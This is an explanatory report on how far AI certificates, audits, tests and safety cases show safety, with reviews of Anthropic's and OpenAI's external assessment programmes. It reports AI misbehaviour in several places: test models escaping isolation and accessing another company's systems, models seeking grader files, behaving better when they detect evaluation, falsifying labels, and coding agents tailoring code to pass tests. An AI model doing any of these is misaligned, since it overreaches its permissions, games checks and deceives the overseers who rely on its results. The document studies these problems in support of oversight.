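Some products will escape assessment for longer. A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the postponed duties take effect can keep selling the same model without certification until the design changes significantly. The full duties then apply. Frequently updated recruitment software could reach that point soon, while an old system that nobody improves could stay on sale for years.

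### Certificates held by leading developers

Several large AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but they differ in how clearly they describe the scope.

Microsoft's certificates cover named products. The company announced one for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service through which it rents out models including OpenAI's, and for Security Copilot. It also says in its documentation that independent auditors regularly check Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat against the standard. When a customer rents an OpenAI model through Azure, the certificate covers Microsoft's management of that service, not how OpenAI trained or tested the model.

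IBM's certificate covers the AI management system for its Granite family of open language models, according to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

In January 2025, Anthropic announced that Schellman, which ANAB accredits, had certified its AI management system (Anthropic, 2025). This was six months before the publication of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out rules for AI certifiers. The announcement mentions rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. The certificate covers the management system under which Anthropic does this testing, not the behaviour of Claude itself.

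The announcement does not give the certificate's scope and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate itself. An Anthropic support article lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. That suggests the scope centres on those products, but the article does not define it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records the certificate without a scope.

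Public evidence conflicts on whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The introduction to its Trust Portal lists four ISO standards on information security and privacy but not ISO/IEC 42001, and OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, has no column for it. However, StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), a page from an independent tracker of company certificates, records that the portal listed ISO/IEC 42001 on 10 June. OpenAI may hold the certificate and leave it out of its summaries, so the omissions don't show that it has none. If OpenAI does hold one, its scope is unclear.

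### Did any certificate cover the July 2026 incident?

According to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general, OpenAI models under test left an environment that was meant to be isolated in July 2026 and gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attorneys general relied on public reports. OpenAI had independent audits of its security controls at the time. Did any of them cover the isolation of its test environments?

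OpenAI's public pages only partly show what its certificates examine. The compliance page covers ten products and programmes, all of them services for customers, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding assistant Codex. According to the Trust Portal, the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the security management system for the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. Neither page mentions an environment for testing unreleased models.

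This doesn't prove that the test environment was outside every audit. Internal environments can share networks, staff accounts and monitoring tools with customer products. If this one did, an auditor who examined those shared controls would have examined some of the test environment's protections. The details would be in the full scope statements, the Statement of Applicability and the system description in the SOC 2 report. OpenAI shares the SOC 2 report only with customers who have an account on the portal.

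The public record doesn't show whether a certificate covered the isolation of the environment. The incident is therefore not evidence that a certificate failed, because isolation may have been outside its scope. A customer also could not have relied on OpenAI's published list of audited products as evidence that the company's test environments were secure.

Even if a certificate had covered the environment, the audit might not have examined the danger to outsiders. ISO/IEC 27001 has controls for separating networks and for keeping test systems apart from live ones, but they exist mainly to protect an organisation's own information, for instance by stopping a programmer's experiment from damaging customer data. In July, the systems at risk belonged to another company. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI kept its tests away from its customers' files without asking what a model under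 test could do to other organisations.

OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers a period that ended on 30 June 2026, before the incident. The next report could mention the incident, but only if the auditor's description of the system includes the test environment.

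## How much does a passed audit or test show about safety?

Suppose the payroll company finds that the coding agent has passed an audit or test covering the right product, version and hazard. How much more the company should trust the agent depends mostly on how often an unsafe agent would also pass.

### What a pass changes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the size of the change:

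P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(pass | safe) × P(safe) + P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

P(safe) is the prior, the probability the customer gave to the system being safe before seeing the result. P(pass | safe) and P(pass | unsafe) are the shares of safe and unsafe systems, respectively, that pass. "Safe" needs a definite meaning here, for example that the agent hides failed tests in no more than 5 per cent of cases.

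Suppose 900 of 1,000 coding agents are safe, so the prior probability that an agent is safe is 90 per cent. Auditors pass 95 per cent of the safe agents, or 855. If they also pass 70 of the 100 unsafe ones, 855 of the 925 agents that pass are safe, so a pass raises the probability of safety from 90 to about 92 per cent. If stricter auditors pass the same 855 safe agents but only 10 unsafe ones, 855 of the 865 that pass are safe, or about 99 per cent.

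| Unsafe agents that pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 70% | 92% | 60% |
| 10% | 99% | 33% |

In the top row, safe and unsafe agents pass equally often, so the customer learns nothing from the result. In the middle row, the customer learns very little from a pass, but a fail is worth taking seriously. Customers rarely see fails, though, because companies publish their certificates but not their failed audits.

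How confident a customer should be after a pass also depends on how confident they were before it. A customer who knows nothing about a supplier and starts at 50 per cent confidence would reach 58 per cent after a pass from the lenient auditors and 90 per cent after a pass from the strict ones.

The three documents the payroll company received from its supplier count as three separate passes only if the audits were independent of one another. If they were, and each audit was lenient, the three together would raise the probability from 90 to about 96 per cent. But if all three auditors looked at policies and approvals and none tested the agent, an agent that got past one would probably get past the others, so the second and third documents would add almost nothing.

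### Factory audits in Gujarat

Customers rarely know how often unsafe systems pass an audit or test, because finding out requires rechecking the same systems with a more reliable method. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports such a recheck of audited factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. The auditors visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. The rules are strict on paper. Audit teams need recertification every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports.

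Engineers from independent colleges repeated the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Of every 100 plants, 93 passed but only 41 complied, so at least 52 of those that passed should have failed. That means the auditors passed at least 88 per cent of the plants that broke the limit. Learning that a plant had passed could raise the estimated chance that it complied from 41 per cent to 44 per cent at most.

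The engineers usually came some days after the auditors, and a plant's emissions vary, so a few of these plants may have complied on the day of the audit. But that can't explain why auditors put 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, when the engineers found only 19 per cent there. Some auditors also seem to have skipped some measurements, since plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

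Duflo and colleagues then ran an experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed the auditors' incentives over two years:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning.
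- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of all readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest firms. A pass also became much better evidence of compliance. Across all pollutants, at most about 66 per cent of the readings that auditors reported as compliant under the old rules really were, compared with at most about 92 per cent under the new ones.

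The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost all of it in water. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and they were also the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

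The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the results. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own.

An organisation seeking AI certification hires and pays its own certifier, the same arrangement that caused the trouble in Gujarat. That doesn't show that AI auditors invent results, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They also note that each auditor has more reputation to lose in a market with few auditors, though recent American experience makes them doubt that reputation is enough by itself.

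A regulator could assign AI auditors at random and pay them centrally without much technical difficulty, but back-checks would be harder to copy. An engineer can sample a chimney again a week later with the same method and compare the reading with a fixed legal limit. A second AI assessor would need the same version of the model, the same access and an agreed test. An audit of a management system doesn't produce a reading to compare. Penalties also matter. In Gujarat, honest reports went to a regulator that could have a plant's electricity cut off, while the usual reader of an AI certificate is a customer deciding whether to buy.

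### Certified workplaces and injuries

A certificate can still be informative about safety, even when it covers only procedures. The best evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard since replaced by ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it required organisations to have certain processes and did not set a maximum number of injuries.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for US workplaces. Certified workplaces were safer on average, partly because workplaces with fewer injuries than comparable ones were more likely to seek certification (a selection effect). Certification also reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent overall, and those that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 per cent.

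To separate improvement from selection, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. Suppose yearly injuries fell from 10 to 7 at certified workplaces and from 10 to 9 at their matches. Certified workplaces would probably have had one fewer injury anyway, so the researchers would attribute only the other two to certification. This works only if injuries would have changed by the same amount in both groups without certification. A new manager who cared about safety might both seek the certificate and reduce injuries in other ways, and the researchers would then wrongly attribute those reductions to certification too.

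*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), a Danish study, found less improvement. It compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 others between 2010 and 2018. The risk of a severe accident was already 14 per cent lower at the certified workplaces two years before certification, and it was 15 per cent lower three years after. Either safer workplaces chose to apply, or workplaces made their improvements early, while preparing to apply.

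The two studies used different injury data from different countries, so both could be right. In both, certified workplaces were safer on average, but it is less certain whether certification made them safer.

A buyer choosing between two suppliers may not care whether certified companies are safer because certification improved them or because careful companies are more likely to get certified, since the certificate is useful either way. The difference matters much more to a government considering compulsory certification. Once careless companies have to get the certificate too, it no longer distinguishes the careful ones, and its only remaining benefit is any improvement that certification causes.

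Averages can also hide bad cases. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts*, a study of Danish workplaces, found that a small group of certified workplaces put considerably less effort into safety than uncertified ones. Another small group had plenty of formal procedures but did little practical work to prevent accidents, which the study describes as a possible sign of window dressing.

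These results transfer best to AI failures that, like workplace injuries, are common, have known causes and can be prevented if the organisation is more careful, such as the payroll team forgetting to rerun its tests. They transfer poorly to failures that nobody has thought of or that are too rare to count. The incentives also differ, because an employer bears some of the cost when its own staff get hurt, while an AI developer's mistakes often harm its customers' customers. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would be hard to run because ordinary AI failures, such as a false report by a coding agent, rarely enter any official count.

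### What a clean test shows

Testing the system itself gets around the problem of relying on procedures, but a test can only show so much, and the limit is easy to calculate. Suppose every trial has the same probability of failure, p, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that could still plausibly produce a clean test is the one at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

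(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n trials produce no failures, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the payroll auditor's 40 code changes, the rule gives an upper limit of 7.5 per cent, and the exact limit is about 7 per cent.

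A thousand trials without a failure put the failure rate below 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If people use the system ten million times a day, that still allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show which. A system that failed once in every 1,000 uses, or 10,000 times a day, would still pass the test 37 per cent of the time. Lowering the limit to ten failures a day would take three million clean trials.

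The pharmacy chain from the earlier example wanted no more than one dangerous answer per 100,000 questions. To show this by testing alone, its pharmacists would have to grade 300,000 answers, 30 times as many as they did, and find no dangerous ones. If they found one, the number they had to grade would rise to about 470,000. A second AI model could do the grading, but if it found no dangerous answers, it might have missed them.

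### Failures too rare to test for

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system that should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait about 114 years for the first failure.

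A limit this strict is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a critical system fails on average once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that a clean record is limited evidence of future reliability. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a system and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, the odds are only even that it will run for another t hours without one. For example, after a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another thousand is about 50%. Anyone who wants much better odds needs strong evidence from another source.

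Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also add a new fault, which only more testing will reveal. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would still take about 340,000 years.

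The developer's record is another possible source of confidence, and it bears directly on certificates for management systems. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has produced n successful products out of n, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2) for an observer with no other information. After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. This is decent support for an ordinary product, but it falls far short of one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the next product resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini say that software engineers have no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

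Combining several safeguards can reduce risk a great deal, but it is hard to show by how much. If two filters each miss 1 per cent of dangerous answers and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. If the same oddly worded questions cause both to fail, together they could miss nearly one in 100. Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated.

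Littlewood and Strigini stood by their conclusion 18 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that faster computers had made it feasible to simulate very long tests, but that doubts then shifted to the test itself, such as whether the program that judged the answers was right. They said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability people can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also warned engineers not to retreat "into compliance-based schemes" in response to these limits, because such schemes give people little incentive to learn what works.

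Many AI products don't need anything close to aviation's standard. If a chatbot gives a mildly wrong answer once in 10,000 uses, its developer can discover the problem in real use and correct it. That approach doesn't work for harms so severe that even one would be unacceptable.

### Why AI strains the assumptions

The calculations above assume that the test is a fair sample of the system's later use, that trials are independent, and that the failure rate is constant. All three assumptions are less likely to hold for AI than for a flight computer.

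Models and their uses change. A developer can retest each new version, but even if the model stays the same, the pharmacy might offer its chatbot in another language, or customers might start asking about a drug that was just in the news. Littlewood and Strigini caution that the same software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one setting from results in another.

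Test questions are often alike. An automated tool can turn one question about children's doses into 1,000 slightly different versions. If the model handles the first correctly, it will probably handle most of the others correctly too, so the 1,000 results provide much less information than the 1,000 independent results the rule of three requires.

Attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 random wordings would find no such wording 99 per cent of the time, but an attacker who used a computer to try 300,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Until the developer blocked that wording, the attacker could reuse it and share it with others, and the safeguards would fail on nearly every attempt instead of one in 100,000.

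### When a model recognises the test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. Running more trials doesn't help if the model detects those too, because they show only how it behaves in tests.

There is evidence that models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, describes experiments that altered this awareness directly. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. Some models also searched for the program that would grade them, looking for files with names such as "grader.py".

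In October 2026 this problem affected Apollo Research's assessment of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* reports that Argon misbehaved significantly less than earlier Gemini models but mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, which reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement. Apollo had access to Argon's chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, Argon wrote in its chain-of-thought, "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Reasoning addressed to an assessor is weak evidence of what a model would do unobserved.

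Argon also scored close to the maximum on Apollo's tests of whether a model is capable of sabotage. Scores that high don't show how much further a model's abilities go, and Apollo became less confident about the extent of Argon's abilities as well.

A month earlier, Apollo Research tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Astra mentioned being in a test in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, and Apollo had only three days for the work. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

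The awareness that Astra put into words can't explain the whole drop. If Astra had behaved like Sol whenever it did not mention a test, and it mentioned tests about as often in the label task as elsewhere, it would still have falsified labels in about a fifth of runs. Astra may have improved, or it may have recognised many more tests than it mentioned, since a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences its answer. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

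Bayes' rule shows how much less informative this uncertainty can make a pass. The strict auditors described earlier passed 10 per cent of unsafe agents, and a pass from them raised the probability of safety from 90 to 99 per cent. If half of all unsafe agents recognise the test and behave well throughout, the auditors still catch 90 per cent of the other half, but 55 per cent of unsafe agents now pass. A pass then raises the probability of safety only to 94 per cent. Awareness is not itself a sign that a model is dangerous, because a safe agent may also recognise the test and act exactly as it would anywhere else.

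Assessors can try to measure whether a model knows it is being tested, but they need access to the model to do it. At the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also studied whether the models could distinguish tests from real use. The researchers could read the full chain-of-thought of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects tests that rely on outputs alone, especially tests for deception, and that outside assessors therefore need to see more of what happens inside the model.

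## What would be stronger evidence than a certificate?

Engineers in several dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A certificate can confirm that a developer follows its procedures, and a test can estimate how often a model fails, but neither explains why a particular system is safe enough to use. Other experts can look for weak points in a safety case, but they need to see the evidence to do this well. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a few outside organisations much more access to such evidence.

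### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Until then, companies in such industries had mostly shown they were safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of a whole system (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). For example, a chemical plant can use only approved valves and still explode for a reason no rule covers.

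A safety case has five main parts:

- The claim states an outcome, such as how rarely the system will cause a certain harm.
- The context specifies the version of the system, who will use it, for what, and with which safeguards.
- The evidence includes test results, logs and expert reports.
- The argument explains why this evidence is enough to support the claim.
- The known doubts are the assumptions that could be wrong and the risk that remains.

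Buhl and colleagues insist that the claim be about an outcome. A developer can't just show that its design meets a standard or that it used the best available tests. Showing that it followed its own safety framework isn't enough either, unless it also explains why doing so keeps the risk acceptable. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

The paper sketches a case for an imaginary language model that anyone with a free account could use. The claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No test could show this directly, so the argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, and evaluations check that the model lacks them. The case also allows for a year of improvements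 in prompting and tools, after which the developer has to write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and don't claim the argument would be sound.

### A short safety case for a coding agent

Suppose the payroll company wants to let its coding agent release small changes without a second programmer's approval. The claim is that the agent's errors will cause no more than one incident of wrong pay a year. The context is one version of the agent, working only on the payroll software and making 8,000 small changes a year. The argument has four steps:

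| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent makes an error that would affect pay in about 1 per cent of changes, or 80 a year | A review of past changes |
| The company's server tests every change and blocks any that fail | Server settings and logs |
| The tests miss fewer than 0.5 per cent of such errors | Programmers planted 600 errors in copies of the software, and the tests caught them all |
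| The agent does not tailor its code to pass the tests | **Only technical research can support this step** |

If every step holds, the tests will miss at most 0.4 errors a year (0.5 per cent of 80), well within the limit. An auditor can check the server's settings and logs, and the company's own programmers can plant the errors.

The planted errors resemble honest mistakes, though. An agent rewarded in training for passing tests may also write code that gives the right answer only in the cases the tests cover. If the agent did this in one change in 1,000, eight faulty changes would go live each year and the tests wouldn't catch any of them. To keep the total below one, the agent would have to do this in fewer than about one change in 13,000. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about 40,000 trials with no cases, and the result would hold only if the agent behaved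 the same way in trials as in real work.

Researchers at the agent's developer could look for training tasks that rewarded such code, study the model's internals while it works, and compare its behaviour in tests with logs of real use. These methods probably cannot yet support a figure as low as one in 13,000. The company should therefore list this step, which a certificate would not have highlighted, among the known doubts. It might also decide to keep human approval for any change to the code that calculates pay.

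### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can also be useless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably come into contact with a very hot pipe. This danger had existed for decades, and he concluded that a competent safety case would have identified it and prevented the loss. But most people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. QinetiQ, the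 project's independent adviser, failed to check the work properly.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that the task itself encourages this kind of failure. Because of confirmation bias, engineers who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson preferred methods in which engineers start from a possible accident and work out how the system could cause it.

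Haddon-Cave kept the basic method but wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", to make engineers think about danger. Some AI safety researchers have since proposed that developers write both a risk case, to argue that the system is dangerous, and a safety case, to argue that it is not. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. This is a weak objection to the AI proposal, because arguing the opposite side could expose mistakes in a safety case whatever the inventors of risk cases intended.

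Feakins and colleagues mainly reply that documents like the Nimrod's, which safety engineers call "paper safety", come from doing the work badly. They say engineers should base the argument on their risk management work, start before the system is built, and keep the case up to date until the system is retired.

By this standard, Feakins and colleagues find most proposals for frontier AI safety cases inadequate. In a typical proposal, the developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to release. The safety case for an aircraft engine also includes the design decisions engineers make over many years to reduce the chance of an accident, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of it. An AI developer could change the training data to limit what a model knows about weapons, or consider, before building a new kind of model, whether its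 reasoning would be harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that used test results as direct support for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

Starting earlier would fix a weakness, but it only partly answers Leveson's objection. People who spend years collecting evidence for the conclusion their employer wants can be just as biased as people who collect it in a month. The comparison with aircraft engines is also limited, because nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour the way an engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker fan blade will be.

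There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but practitioners have an obvious interest in thinking so. The evidence is better for the workplace safety certificates discussed earlier. The advantage of a safety case is that a critic can find the exact step that fails, as with the payroll company's coding agent, but this only helps if someone looks.

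### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results on tasks. OpenAI proposes that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run of this kind. That is much earlier than a release decision, so it partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues. The earlier timing also makes sense because a model can do damage before release, as the incident at Hugging Face in July showed.

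A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises the details. The documentation should cover three matters:

- how the developer avoids rewarding harmful behaviour in training
- how it keeps the model inside its isolated environment
- how it monitors what the model does

If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert within a set time, training should stop automatically. A new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

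OpenAI's guidelines also address confirmation bias. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in its argument, estimates the risk separately, and sets out both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond before senior leaders decide whether the run can go ahead. This resembles a risk case, and it gives at least one person a reason to look for bad news. However, the dissenter works for OpenAI and may share the training team's assumptions, just as almost everyone who worked on the Nimrod safety case shared the same assumptions.

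OpenAI acknowledges that these documents fall short of safety cases in other industries. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. The guidelines therefore describe what OpenAI is trying to build, but don't establish that it has a sound safety case for any particular model.

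### Reviewing procedure and reviewing substance

Someone outside the company can review a safety case or other risk assessment in two ways. A procedural review checks whether the company did what it promised, and a substantive review checks whether its evidence and reasoning support its conclusion.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary policy for catastrophic risks, in force since 8 July. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out the dangers its models pose, its safeguards and its reasons for continuing.

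About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Under the policy, this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, the reviewer could check whether Anthropic published each Risk Report on time and shared the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, as it promised. Anthropic could pass on both points even if the report badly underestimated the risk.

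Substantive reviewers comment on whether a Risk Report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. They also judge whether Anthropic had good reason to redact parts of the public version. The policy makes a review of this kind compulsory only when a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic would have to conclude that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress was running at twice its earlier pace and AI's own research work was plausibly a major reason.
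- It is "significantly redacted", which means that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

Anthropic's leaders decide whether a report meets these conditions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also declare a report significantly redacted. The Trust can request an outside review even if neither condition is met, but that review may be private.

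The policy has fairly strict rules on who can carry out a compulsory review. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. Reviewers must also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a firm that depends entirely on AI companies for its income. They may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The timing is weaker, because reviewers comment only after Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have approved the report. They then have 30 days, so a critical review could arrive after the company has acted. Anthropic says it is working towards getting the full review before its board and the Trust consider the report.

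### Published reviews of Anthropic's reasoning

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has published substantive reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the earlier of the two, appeared on 20 October and covers the section on the danger that a model with access to important systems might sabotage them. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could find gaps in the reasoning but couldn't check the evidence behind it.

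Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change their conclusions during the publication process. Even so, a veto makes favourable reviews less informative. If a company can block unfavourable reviews, readers will see mostly praise, however good or bad the company's reasoning is. The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't give Anthropic a veto over compulsory reviews, so this review had weaker terms than a compulsory one.

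METR had much more access for its next review. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, but that outside experts could examine this information and publish their conclusions.

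METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. The section covers the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that people can no longer manage the results. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A procedural reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic compared its models with the threshold without having any reason to question the result.

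The same disagreement could arise over whether a model is highly capable, which is one of the conditions for a compulsory review. Anthropic would then decide for itself whether it had to bring in an outside reviewer, unless the Trust asked for one.

METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

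Readers of the study therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points they can't check. That is still better than trusting only Anthropic, since METR has less to gain from a favourable answer. But if two competent reviewers could interpret the same hidden evidence differently, one reviewer's conclusion isn't enough. A review by a second organisation with the same access would help more than a longer public summary.

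Readers can't tell from these reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures. In its policy, Anthropic promises that outside reviewers' findings on compulsory reviews will be public, but it makes no such promise about the annual procedural review.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI then set out what it wanted them to examine. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the first item was OpenAI's safety cases. Assessors would ask a substantive question, whether the evidence holds up, and a procedural one, whether staff followed the conditions in the case. For instance, a safety case may assume that someone reads every high-priority alert within an hour. If nobody does, the argument fails even if the reasoning was good.

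On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for harmful behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including problems that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
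- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor and correct its training runs.

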